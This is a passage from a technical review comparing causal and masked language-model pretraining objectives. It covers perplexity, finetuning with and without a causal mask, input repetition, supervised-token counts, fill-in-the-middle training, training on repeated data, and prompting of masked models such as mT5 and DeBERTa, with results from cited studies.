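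The mixture's perplexity disadvantage did not shrink in larger models. The hybrid's perplexity was 4.6% above that of CLM at 125 million parameters and 5.2% above it at 6.7 billion. For the hybrid with prefix, the excess grew from 7.6% to 12.4%. In gap-filling, however, the hybrid with prefix nearly matched the fully masked model at the largest size. When the models had to pick a missing word from 32 candidates, the fully masked model led by 71.0 to 68.8 at the smallest size and by 78.7 to 78.5 at the largest. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that masking adds noise to the text and leaves fewer tokens for next-token prediction, which would hurt continuation more than gap-filling.

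Bidirectional attention over a prefix did little to improve prediction of the text that follows it. The models were tested on predicting the last fifth of each document from the first four-fifths. At 355 million parameters, the prefix model's perplexity was 16.05 with causal attention over the opening and 15.88 with bidirectional attention. The CLM model, which has no bidirectional attention, reached 15.67.

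The models ranked differently after finetuning. The team finetuned every model on six GLUE classification tasks, once with a causal mask and once with bidirectional attention, using a classification head on a special token at the end of the text. The table gives average accuracy.

| Pretraining objective | 355M, causal mask | 355M, bidirectional | 6.7B, causal mask | 6.7B, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
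| CLM | 85.8 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 80.3 |
| Prefix | 85.8 | 86.2 | – | – |
| Causal masked | 85.2 | 85.1 | – | – |
| Fully masked | 81.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 91.0 |
| Hybrid | 85.9 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| Hybrid with prefix | 86.1 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 90.3 |

At 6.7 billion parameters, with the better mask for each model, the fully masked model scores 91.0 after finetuning, the hybrid with prefix 90.3, and CLM 88.6. The hybrid with prefix therefore recovers most of the fully masked model's finetuning advantage over CLM, but loses 1.8 points in zero-shot accuracy.

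At 355 million parameters, CLM, which has neither bidirectional attention nor bidirectional context, scores 85.8. The causal masked model, which has only bidirectional context, scores 85.2, and the prefix model, which has only bidirectional attention, scores 86.2. The fully masked model has both and scores 88.0. Either property alone makes little difference, and the advantage appears when a model learns to fill gaps while reading in both directions. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that bidirectional context teaches a model to use bidirectional attention well. The pattern is weaker at 125 million parameters, where the fully masked model leads CLM by only 0.8 points and the hybrid with prefix beats both.

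The gap at 6.7 billion parameters also varies widely across tasks. The fully masked model leads CLM by 5.1 points on recognising paraphrases and by 6.5 on RTE, a small set of inference problems like the pigeon example. Those two tasks account for four-fifths of the total difference. On the two tasks with a single sentence as input, judging grammaticality and sentiment, it leads by 0.4 and 0.1. Bidirectional attention should matter most on tasks that compare two sentences, since under a causal mask the model encodes the first sentence before it has read the second. But the paraphrase and RTE datasets are also the smallest of the six, so the quality of the pretrained network may matter more there.

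### Switching the mask at finetuning

Pretraining with CLM and then removing the causal mask for finetuning did not combine the strengths of both objectives in these experiments. At 6.7 billion parameters, removing the mask lowered the CLM model's score from 88.6 to 80.3, and the drop was about as large at every other size. Adding a causal mask to the fully masked model lowered its score from 91.0 to 82.6, well below the CLM model's original 88.6. An encoder's advantage in finetuning thus depends on keeping the attention pattern it was pretrained with.

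The size of the loss depended on the pretraining objective. CLM lost 8.3 points, the hybrid, which was also trained to fill gaps, lost 4.1, and the causal masked model lost almost nothing. Neither the hybrid nor the causal masked model had ever used bidirectional attention, so the unfamiliar attention pattern can't be the only cause. A network trained to predict the next word at every position seems to be harmed most.

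The result conflicts with the 2025 experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in which a causal decoder gained from the same switch after long finetuning on many tasks at once. Artetxe and colleagues finetuned on one task at a time, for about 2,000 to 124,000 steps.

### Filling a gap with a causal model

CLM models have another way to use the text on both sides of a gap, which needs no change to the network. Let l be the text before the gap and r the text after it. For a candidate word w,

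p(w | l, r) = p(l, w, r) / Σᵥ p(l, v, r)

where v runs over all the candidates. The denominator is the same for each of them, so the candidate that makes the whole text most probable is also the most probable word given both sides. A causal model can compute p(l, w, r) by inserting w and adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. The words after the gap count because each candidate makes them more or less probable.

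The team compared this whole-text scoring with direct infilling on MNLI, without finetuning. The prompt was the first sentence, the word "right?", a gap for "Yes", "No" or "Also", and the second sentence. The CLM model with whole-text scoring beat the fully masked model with direct infilling at four of the five sizes. It scored 55.3 against 54.0 at 6.7 billion parameters, and trailed by half a point at 2.7 billion. The hybrid model could use either method with the same weights, and at the largest size it scored 54.5 with whole-text scoring and 51.3 with infilling.

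The causal model needs one pass through the text for each candidate, which is practical for three labels but not for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. When there are few possible answers, though, pretraining a model to fill gaps gives it no clear advantage in filling them. The fully masked model also scores only slightly behind in a zero-shot task that suits its format.

The main zero-shot results leave out the fully masked model, which has a zero-shot score only on MNLI. The study therefore measures how much adding masking to CLM hurts zero-shot performance, but provides little evidence of how much replacing CLM with masking would hurt it. The study also used a causal mask when it evaluated the hybrid with prefix zero-shot, although that model could have processed the questions bidirectionally. No prompt contained solved examples, so the study didn't test in-context learning.

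Each model processed 100 billion training tokens, but the fully masked models computed a loss on only about 15 billion of them, while CLM computed a loss on all of them. This difference could also explain CLM's lead in text prediction, though not its deficit in finetuning. Artetxe and colleagues masked only single tokens, at a single rate, so the results may not carry over to span corruption.

### Encoding a word before the rest is known

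The usual explanation for the finetuning advantage is that, under a causal mask, the vectors of early tokens contain no information about later ones, a limit Raffel and colleagues illustrated with translation. In "The bank was steep and muddy", an encoder can resolve the meaning of "bank" in its first few layers and build on that in the rest, while a causal decoder can resolve it only at a later position.

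A classification head on the last token has access to the whole text, but that token draws on vectors at earlier positions, which were computed without the text that followed them. The last positions would have to correct for that missing context, work that an encoder spreads over the entire sentence.

If this explanation is right, the harm should be greatest at the beginning of the input. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) includes such a test on models that process images as well as text. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch like a token. The test used the vector at each patch to identify the objects in it. Accuracy was 62% with a causal mask and 76% with bidirectional attention for the first patch, 69% and 79% for the second, and 71% and 79% for the third. As the explanation predicts, the gap shrinks as later patches in the causal model can attend to more of the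 image, although image patches are only an analogy for words.

### Giving a causal model the text twice

A more direct test changes the input and keeps the network and its mask the same. If a text appears twice in a row, every token in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) applied this to embeddings, single vectors that represent whole texts. A search system can compare two texts by the angle between their embeddings. Embeddings are commonly made by averaging the vectors at all the tokens.

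In their example, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" should be closer to "Summer is her favorite but not the temp" than to "She loves summer for the warm evenings". But in a causal model, the vectors for "She loves summer" are identical in the two sentences that begin that way, because they contain no information about what follows. Averaging the vectors in each sentence therefore makes those two sentences look more alike than they are.

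Springer and colleagues had GPT-4 write sets of sentences with this structure and ran them through Mistral-7B, a causal decoder. They averaged only the vectors for the shared opening words in the second copy of each sentence. These averages would have been identical with a single copy, but with two, the query was typically closer to its paraphrase than to the sentence with a different ending, so the early tokens had picked up information from later ones. In a further test, ordinary embeddings did well when the decisive words came in the first half of a sentence and badly when they came in the second, while embeddings from repeated input did well in both cases.

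Before finetuning, repeating the text raised Mistral-7B's average score from 45.88 to 55.07 on part of MTEB, a collection of embedding tasks such as retrieval and clustering. Two Llama 2 models gained 5.6 and 10.5 points. But missing context may not account for the whole improvement. An older method prompts the model to summarise the text in one word and takes the vector at the last token. It scored 54.96 with a single copy, so a causal model can gather most of what is needed at the end of a text if prompted to do so.

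Repeating the input helped much less after finetuning. Springer and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on pairs of matching texts, using the last token's vector as the embedding, and scored 63.98 with one copy of the input and 64.68 with two. Removing the causal mask and training on one copy gave 64.23. Repetition helped more with averaged token vectors, raising the score from 62.96 to 64.22. Averaging should suffer more from early tokens, whose vectors contain little context. The team could not fully explain why repetition helps when the embedding comes from the last token. They suggest that the early tokens' intermediate vectors are still the bottleneck, or that the ordinary last-token embedding is a poor starting point for finetuning.

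*Causal2Vec* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain. It uses a small bidirectional encoder to compress the whole text into one vector, which is placed in front of the causal model's input so that even the first word's representation can draw on the rest of the text. Adding this vector improved scores by 0.38 points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 0.60 for Mistral-7B. For embeddings of whole texts, then, finetuning repairs most of the damage from a causal mask. After finetuning, adding a second copy or a summary of the text gained only 0.4 to 1.3 points in these experiments.

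Repetition also helps models that nobody has finetuned for the task. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated whole prompts to Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. Without reasoning, repeated prompts beat single prompts in 47 of 70 tests and lost in none. With reasoning, repetition made little difference, and they note that reasoning models often learn to restate parts of the request anyway. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating the tokens a model predicts worst helps most.

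A causal mask impairs a model's processing of prompts as well as finetuning examples, because early tokens cannot draw on later context. This limitation can explain why causal models do worse in finetuning. Their advantage in prompting must come from something else that outweighs it.

### Labelling every token

The handicap of causal attention should be most visible in tasks that need an answer for each token. In sequence labelling, for example, a model marks stretches of text such as the names of people, places and organisations. "Leiden" begins an organisation's name in "Leiden University" but is a place in "Leiden is old", and a causal decoder must label it before reading the next word.

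Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, finetuned Llama2-7B on four such tasks with and without its causal mask. Their measure is F1, which combines the share of marked stretches that are correct with the share of true stretches that the model finds. On names, removing the mask from all 32 layers raised F1 from 74.4 to 90.8, and removing it only from the middle 16 layers gave 92.0. The effect on the other tasks was smaller or negative:

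- On splitting sentences into phrases, F1 rose from 86.4 to 88.0.
- On finding the words that signal an event, it rose from 57.4 to 58.4.
- On finding what restaurant reviews praise or criticise, it fell from 48.2 to 40.2. Removing the mask from just one group of eight layers raised it to 54.6.

Dukić and Šnajder also counted how often the words to be labelled are grammatically linked to words on their right. The share was 59% for names, 52% for phrases, 41% for events and 40% for reviews. Llama2-7B's gains followed the same order. Mistral-7B gained on all four tasks, including 8.8 points on reviews, but its gains did not follow that order.

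Part of the gain on names arises because the experiment predicts each word's label from the word's first piece only. If a tokenizer splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den", the causal model has to label the word after reading only "Lei". Names are often rare words that a tokenizer splits, so the causal baseline often lacks the end of the name as well as the words after it. Predicting the label from the last piece would be fairer to causal models.

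The study also pretrained an encoder and a decoder from scratch, each with 68 million parameters. Removing the small decoder's mask for finetuning did not help and made it slightly worse on average. The encoder overtook the decoder on three of the four tasks after about four passes through the training data. Dukić and Šnajder conclude that only large models benefit from removing the mask. Scale is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the 6.7-billion-parameter CLM model of Artetxe and colleagues still lost 8.3 points. The kind of task may matter more. A head on the last token can already use the whole text, so removing the mask adds little information there to offset the disruption to the network. At the first word of a name, however, seeing the words that follow can be decisive.

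Repeating the input gives a decoder context from both sides without the disruption of removing its causal mask. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) finetuned seven decoders both ways on four tasks, covering names, events, restaurant reviews, and requests to banking and hotel assistants. The table gives F1 averaged over the tasks and five runs.

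| Model | Causal mask, one copy | Causal mask, two copies | Mask removed, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 73.5 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 70.5 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 72.8 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.4 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.9 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.3 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.9 | 80.0 | 78.9 |

Adding a second copy of the input text raises scores by between 8 and 15 points, with no change to the network. This is the strongest evidence that causal models do worse at labelling because they can't see the text to the right, although these experiments also read each label from the first piece of the word, where a causal model given one copy hasn't yet seen the rest of the word. The second copy also doubles the computation, but that seems to matter much less, because further copies add computation without new text, and going from two copies to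 five changed the averages by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

In six of the seven models, the second copy also did better than removing the mask, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. This would be expected if removing the mask itself harms performance. Mistral-7B is the exception. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) switched off the causal mask in several decoders without any training and compared the vectors before and after. The vectors changed drastically at almost every layer in two Llama models but hardly changed in Mistral-7B. The researchers speculate that Mistral was pretrained partly with bidirectional attention, perhaps through prefix language modelling. If so, experiments that remove the mask from Mistral-7B, including the one by Springer and colleagues, understate the difficulty of removing it from an ordinary causal model.

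Other recent work also finds that removing the causal mask can do harm. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that enabling bidirectional attention without further training can make a word's vector a poorer representation of the preceding text. In *Learn Before Represent* (2026), a model that had just learned to compress specialist texts from left to right did better at retrieval with causal attention than with bidirectional attention.

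### An encoder and a decoder finetuned with the same mask

If decoders trailed encoders only because they lack right-hand context, giving them bidirectional attention for finetuning should close the gap. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* with matched pairs of encoders and decoders in Japanese and English. They pretrained the encoders with MLM and the decoders with CLM, using 10 billion tokens for models with 0.5 billion parameters and 20 billion for those with 1 billion. They then trained all the models to produce embeddings, with bidirectional attention throughout.

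The encoders still scored higher in all four comparisons, by 4.9 and 2.0 points in Japanese and by 1.5 and 1.8 in English. Okada and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that each 1-billion-parameter English model gave to later tokens. By the end, the share was 45% for the decoder and 44% for the encoder, yet the decoder's embeddings were worse because it used those tokens less effectively. This fits the conclusion from the 355-million-parameter models that bidirectional attention helps when the network has learned to use it during pretraining.

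The paired models differed in design as well as objective, since the encoders followed ModernBERT and the decoders followed Llama. Decoders built like Mistral and Qwen trailed the smaller English encoder by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so design can shift the result by nearly as much as the gap itself. The English gap at 0.5 billion parameters shrank during pretraining, from 2.1 points a quarter of the way through the main stage to 1.5 at the end.

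Much more pretraining reversed the order, with decoders trained on about 10 trillion tokens beating the encoders in all four settings after the same embedding training. Okada and colleagues also finetuned these models on language-understanding tasks with the causal mask in place. In Japanese, the heavily trained 1-billion-parameter decoder led the encoder by 13.8 points on commonsense questions but trailed it by 2.0 on finding answers in a passage. In that second task, the model must make a decision at every token, and even with about 500 times as much pretraining data, the decoder had not made up for the text that the causal mask hides.

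## How many tokens each objective learns from

Causal models' advantage in prompting may come partly from having more training signal. Under CLM, a model has to predict every token it reads. Other objectives use some tokens only as context, so they compute their loss on fewer tokens (called supervised tokens) for the same amount of text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of two likely reasons why CLM gets more out of each unit of computation. The other is that CLM always predicts from left to right, so the network can specialise in that task.

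### The count in a 168-billion-token run

Wang and colleagues trained their six models for 131,072 steps each, with 2,048 sequences of 626 tokens per step. Each model therefore processed 168 billion tokens, but the number of supervised tokens differed by more than a factor of five between models.

| Objective | Supervised tokens per sequence | Share | Supervised tokens in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
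| CLM | 626 | 100% | 168 billion |
| Prefix language modelling | 313 on average | 50% | 84 billion |
| Span corruption | 114 | 18% | 31 billion |

Even the last figure overstates how much text the model learns to predict, because the 114 targets include the markers that separate the missing runs. With runs of three tokens on average, only about 85 of the targets are tokens from the text, or 23 billion over all of training.

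The targets also differ in difficulty. If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient that raises that token's score has size 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.9 therefore has a ninth of the effect of one with a probability of 0.1. A token with visible text on both sides is usually easier to predict, so it tends to teach the model less. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hidden word before "Kong", which a model can fill in without other context. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) found that, on code, the same models predicted the middle of a document better when they could see the end as well as the beginning.

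Targets are harder to predict when more of the text is masked. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, perplexity was 17.7 with 15% of tokens masked, 69 with 40%, and over 1,100 with 80%. At the usual 15%, MLM has fewer targets than CLM, and they are generally easier to predict.

### Runs with equal counts

The BigScience checkpoints allow a rough test of whether a shortage of supervised tokens explains the prefix models' lower scores. Halfway through training, the causal decoder had learned from 84 billion supervised tokens, the same number as the prefix models at the end. At that point it scored 42.4 on EAI-Eval before any finetuning, compared with 43.5 for the finished non-causal decoder and 39.9 for the finished encoder-decoder. The shortage can therefore account for the non-causal decoder's small deficit at the end of training, but not for the encoder-decoder's deficit. However, the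 non-causal decoder had used twice as much computation as the causal decoder to reach the same token count.

Span corruption's shortage of supervised tokens is large enough to affect its score. Doubling the supervised tokens from 84 to 168 billion raised the CLM model's score by 1.8 points. If each halving lowers the score by the same amount, having 5.5 times fewer supervised tokens would lower it by about 4.4 points. This estimate extrapolates from only two checkpoints, but it is close to the observed gap: the causal decoder with span corruption was 4.6 points behind at the halfway checkpoint.

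Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the kind of target matters too. They trained some models with span corruption for 38 billion tokens and then with language modelling for 4 billion. The causal decoder trained this way had about 11 billion supervised tokens, compared with 15 billion for the one trained on span corruption alone for 84 billion tokens, but it scored higher, 38.6 to 37.8. Among the encoder-decoders, the model with fewer supervised tokens scored 4 points higher. A short period of language modelling improved scores more than a larger number of span-corruption targets did, at least on a test that consists of continuing text.

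The number of supervised tokens doesn't fully determine how well a model performs after finetuning, and bidirectional models can evidently get more from each one. At its halfway checkpoint, the non-causal decoder with span corruption had learned from only 15 billion supervised tokens, and after multitask finetuning it scored 52.6 on T0-Eval. The causal decoder of the same size scored 51.4 after learning from 168 billion. On EAI-Eval, however, the causal decoder stayed ahead, 50.4 to 49.0.

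### More targets with the same attention

Several studies changed the number of supervised tokens in a masked model while keeping its bidirectional attention. The simplest way is to mask more of the text. Wettig and colleagues found that a model the size of BERT-Large did better with 40% of tokens masked than with 15%, gaining 0.3 points on MNLI and 1.8 points on finding answers in a passage. Smaller models did best at lower rates, about 20% at 124 million parameters and 15% at 51 million. In longer training runs, 40% and 15% performed about equally. Later encoders, including the Ettin models, have also moved away from 15%.

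Masking more of a text gives the model more tokens to predict but leaves it less context to use. Wettig and colleagues separated these two effects. To have the model predict fewer tokens than were masked, they ignored the loss on some of the masked tokens. To have it predict more, they trained it on several copies of each text, with different tokens masked in each. The table shows the average score on five GLUE tasks after finetuning.

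| Tokens masked in each copy | Tokens predicted | Copies of each text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 89.0 |
| 40% | 20% | 1 | 88.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 88.7 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 89.5 |
| 10% | 40% | 4 | 89.8 |
| 5% | 40% | 8 | 90.0 |

The first two rows have identical inputs and need the same computation, so losing half the supervised tokens lowers the score by half a point. The gains in the last three rows are harder to interpret because the extra copies also multiply the computation. Each row comes from a single pretraining run.

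*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) goes further and computes a loss on every token. A bidirectional model could copy the visible words, so *ELECTRA* makes copying unreliable. A small masked model replaces 15% of the words with plausible alternatives, perhaps turning "your party" into "your wedding", and the main network judges whether each token is the original. After pretraining, *ELECTRA* discards the small model and finetunes the main one.

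ELECTRA averaged 85.0 on GLUE with a loss on all tokens, but 82.4 with a loss on only the 15% of positions chosen for replacement, barely above the 82.2 of a comparable BERT. Clark and colleagues also trained a model closer to MLM, which predicted the original token at every position. It scored 84.3, compared with 82.4 for a version that did so only at the chosen 15%. Small ELECTRA models still beat small BERT models when both had trained almost to convergence, so the gain was not just from faster learning.

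A shortage of supervised tokens therefore holds masked encoders back, but they still beat causal models in finetuning. Removing the shortage would widen their lead. These experiments didn't test whether it would also help with prompting. ELECTRA's main network would be awkward to prompt anyway, because it classifies each token instead of generating text.

### Predicting the next word in damaged text

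The hybrid objective of Artetxe and colleagues is a different test because it keeps a loss on every token. It masks about 15% of the tokens in 90% of texts, so about 86% of all tokens train next-word prediction. But its perplexity was still 4 to 5% higher than CLM's.

Something other than the number of next-word targets must be raising the hybrid's perplexity, because the prefix model has far fewer of these targets, about 55% of all tokens, and still has a lower perplexity. At 125 million parameters, perplexity was 22.23 for CLM, 22.75 for the prefix model and 23.26 for the hybrid. At 355 million, it was 17.49, 18.06 and 18.19. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the prefix model's deficit against CLM to its smaller number of supervised tokens, which is plausible.

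One of two other causes they suggest is that learning to use both left-only and two-sided context might give the network conflicting signals. They doubt that this matters much in large models. A lasting conflict should have hurt both abilities, but the hybrid with a prefix nearly catches up with the fully masked model at filling gaps as size increases.

The other possible explanation is noise, and the comparison with the prefix model supports it. When the hybrid model predicts a next word, about one in seven of the preceding words is usually missing. Only one in ten of its training texts is intact, whereas all the texts in the perplexity test are intact. The prefix model always trains on intact text.

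Fill-in-the-middle training gives a causal decoder right-hand context without reducing the number of supervised tokens. Bavarian and colleagues cut a document at two random points and move the middle part to the end, with markers to show where each part begins. The decoder then predicts the rearranged text from left to right, so it has read both the beginning and the end of the document by the time it reaches the middle. The loss is computed on the tokens in all three parts.

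"Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle" trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of either code or ordinary text. Half the models saw every document in its normal order. The rest saw 50% of their documents rearranged, with a middle section moved to the end. Both groups did equally well at predicting normal text and on standard tests, most of which put solved examples in the prompt. In separate, shorter runs, rearranging even 90% of the documents did no noticeable harm, but rearranging all of them did.

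This model and the hybrid were both trained with nine in ten texts altered and a loss on every token, but only the hybrid became worse at predicting ordinary text. The main difference is that fill-in-the-middle leaves long stretches of text whole. Bavarian and colleagues describe a rearranged document as three smaller documents, each of which the model still predicts word by word from left to right. The studies used different data and models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the harm comes from scattered gaps rather than right-hand context.

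The number of supervised tokens matters here too. Bavarian and colleagues say that keeping the loss on the beginning and end of the document was crucial in preliminary experiments, though they don't report the results. Seeing the end makes the middle easier to predict, but the model must first predict the end without the middle, and overall the rearranged document is harder to predict than the original. MLM computes no loss on the visible words, so it trains the model only on the easier predictions.

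No one has shown that fill-in-the-middle training gives a causal model an encoder's finetuning performance. The team that studied fill-in-the-middle did not test classification after finetuning, and in experiments by Artetxe and colleagues, learning to fill gaps under a causal mask gave no advantage on finetuned classification.

### Training on the same text many times

Most of these experiments repeated little or no training text. When text is repeated, masked training can hide different words on each pass, so the model eventually learns from nearly all of them. Repetition should therefore reduce the masked model's disadvantage.

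Much of the evidence comes from masked diffusion models, which are trained like masked language models but with a randomly chosen share of each text hidden, from almost none to all of it. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 of these models and 100 causal ones on 25 to 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes. After one pass over 100 million tokens, the causal model had a much lower loss, 7.07 compared with 10.65 for the masked model. But the best causal model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best masked model reached 3.55 after 500. By then the causal models had begun to overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse on new text.

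Earlier studies found that masked diffusion needs up to 16 times as much computation as CLM to reach the same loss on text that is not repeated. The number of supervised tokens can explain only a small part of this difference. Masked diffusion models hide half the tokens on average and learn only from those, so they should need about twice as much computation based on token count alone.

The masked models' advantage on repeated text now looks smaller. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting by keeping a network's weights small. With the usual weight decay, their 257-million-parameter masked model had a loss of 3.60 and the causal one 3.88. With the stronger setting, the masked model's loss fell to 3.48 and the causal model's to 3.42. The masked model's figure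 is an upper bound on its true loss, so Xu and colleagues call the two comparable. Most of the earlier gap arose because the causal models had too little protection against overfitting.

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. They also trained a causal model to predict the next word in text with randomly hidden words, which separates the effect of the noise from that of the rest of the masked objective. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

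| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLM | 46.8 |
| CLM with words hidden in the input | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| CLM with stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| CLM with dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

Hiding tokens in the input gave the causal model nearly all of the masked model's advantage, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did better than either. In earlier experiments by Prabhudesai and colleagues, hiding tokens had not stopped a causal model from overfitting, but training it to predict the text in 16 different orders brought it close to the masked model. The two teams hid tokens in different ways and used different amounts of data, so it's not clear why their results differ.

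Noise, then, can help or hurt depending on how often the text is repeated. Artetxe and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens from a collection of 112 billion, so their models had little chance to memorise, and missing words only hindered learning. When text is repeated, missing words make it harder to memorise. Xu and colleagues added a second next-word loss, computed on a masked copy of each text, and found a small benefit even with strong weight decay. It lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317 but required a second pass through the network. They also kept the loss on the intact text, so masking did not reduce the number of supervised tokens.

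*Dual-objective Language Models* (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025) provides the best support for the idea that masked models lack training signal. Samuel and Charpentier trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, varying the number of repetitions of the data and the share of training that used each objective. With up to about 16 repetitions, a model that spent only 1/256 of its training on masked text, and the rest on CLM, did substantially better than a purely masked model, even when both answered questions in the masked way, with text visible on both sides. About 125 million tokens of masked text were enough for the model to fill gaps using what it had learned from predicting every next word. The purely causal models overfitted from about 32 repetitions, but they were trained with the ordinary weight decay that Xu and colleagues found too weak.

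### Where the count falls short

CLM learns to predict text quickly in large part because it has more supervised tokens, which could also explain a good part of its zero-shot lead over span corruption. The larger number of tokens doesn't explain why masked models perform better after finetuning, or why 4 billion tokens of language modelling improved a prompted model more than a longer run of span corruption did.

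The number of supervised tokens explains even less about learning from examples in the prompt. The encoder-decoders that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained had half as many supervised tokens as their causal decoders and scored lower, but adding examples to the prompt improved their scores by at least as much. The experiments that directly varied the number of supervised tokens, by changing the masking rate or extending the loss to every token, measured performance only after finetuning, so it is still unknown whether a masked model with more supervised tokens would also get better at learning in context.

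## In-context learning by masked language models

A prompt is a text with its end missing, and CLM trains a model only to continue such texts. MLM provides almost no training in this. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, the last ten tokens of a text are all hidden about once in 170 million texts. A masked model might do badly on prompts because they look so unlike its training texts, whatever else it has learned.

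Span corruption creates a similar mismatch. In *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier explanation that T5 responds poorly to prompts because its pretraining input always contained gap markers and its output was never natural text. T5 also learned to write only short runs of tokens, not whole answers.

This explanation, that only the format is wrong, is weaker than the claim that masked models can't learn from examples in a prompt. Unlike that claim, it implies that a better format should bring out in-context learning in a pretrained model without further training. In early work, Schick and Schütze showed in 2021 that masked models could classify texts by filling a gap with a word such as "yes" or "no", but their method still finetuned the weights on the examples, so it did not settle the question.

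### Prompting mT5 one word at a time

Patel and colleagues used a 3.7-billion-parameter mT5, a multilingual version of T5 also trained with span corruption. Their translation prompt had an instruction, two solved examples and a new sentence, with a gap marker where the new translation should go. The model often filled the gap with only the beginning of a translation, so they kept the first word of its output, added it to the prompt before the gap marker, and ran the model again. They repeated this until the model produced the stop marker that closed each example.

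The team scored translations with a version of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A single fill scored 5.6 on Russian-to-English translation. Adding each complete fill to the prompt raised the score to 17.9, and adding only the first word of each raised it to 26.9. The weights and examples were the same in every case, so the model could translate far better than it did with a single fill.

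Averaged over 182 language pairs, mT5 scored 12.3 with two examples. XGLM, a multilingual causal model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 12.2 with 32 examples, and a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 5.0. XGLM is the fairer comparison, since GPT-3's training data was mostly English. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in architecture, data and training settings, so the result doesn't show that bidirectional context made mT5 better.

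Translation scores alone don't show how much mT5 learned from the examples. Even the "zero-shot" prompts, which scored 13.2, contained examples that mT5 had generated itself. SQuAD, a question-answering test where the answer is in a passage, gives a clearer measure. mT5 gave exactly the right answer 30.2% of the time without examples and 35.4% with 16. When it filled in the mask only once, it scored 23.0% with 16 examples, so the prompting method made a larger difference (12.4 points) than the examples did (5.2 points). In summarisation, two examples barely improved its scores.

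### Generating text with an encoder

The decoder in mT5 had at least practised writing short runs from left to right. An encoder has no such practice, which makes it a harder test. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, used DeBERTa, a Microsoft encoder with 1.5 billion parameters that came out a month after GPT-3. The method leaves the weights alone:

1. Append three mask tokens to the prompt, followed by the end-of-text marker that closed every training text.
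2. Run the network and use only its prediction for the first mask.
3. Write the predicted token in place of that mask and add a new mask before the marker, so that three masks remain.
4. Repeat until the answer is complete.

The two extra masks keep the model from ending the text too early, because it often predicts a full stop when a single mask stands right before the end-of-text marker. Samuel chose three masks because DeBERTa's pretraining had hidden runs of up to three tokens. In German-to-English translation with one example, the model scored 22.4 with two masks, 23.7 with three and 23.9 with four. An older method, which repeatedly resampled tokens throughout the answer, scored no more than 2.6. Weller and colleagues later used Samuel's procedure to test the Ettin encoders.

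The procedure is slow because every new token can change every vector in an encoder, so the network has to process the whole text again at each step. A causal decoder can store and reuse the vectors it has computed, because new tokens don't change them.

### Ranking answers by pseudo-likelihood

A causal model can rank the answers to a multiple-choice question by their log-probabilities. The usual substitute for a masked model is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides one token at a time and leaves the rest visible. For a prompt c and an answer w₁ to wₖ, it is

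PLL(w | c) = Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | c, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, (mask), wᵢ₊₁, …, wₖ)

Unlike the terms in the chain rule, these terms don't combine into the probability of the answer. Their sum can be far too high when the pieces of a word are easy to predict from each other. DeBERTa's tokenizer splits "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces, each of which is almost certain given the other eight. The word scores −2.1, while the far more common "super" scores −9.6.

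Samuel reduced the problem by also hiding the next two tokens:

score(w | c) = Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | c, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, (mask), (mask), (mask), wᵢ₊₃, …, wₖ)

On ReCoRD, where a model chooses the name that belongs in a sentence about a news story, this change raised DeBERTa's zero-shot accuracy from 80.9 to 87.1. Scoring the same text strictly from left to right gave 77.2. GPT-3's similarly sized model scored 84.1, so which model did better depended on how DeBERTa was scored. The pseudo-likelihood methods also need a separate pass through the network for every token of the answer.

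### DeBERTa compared with GPT-3

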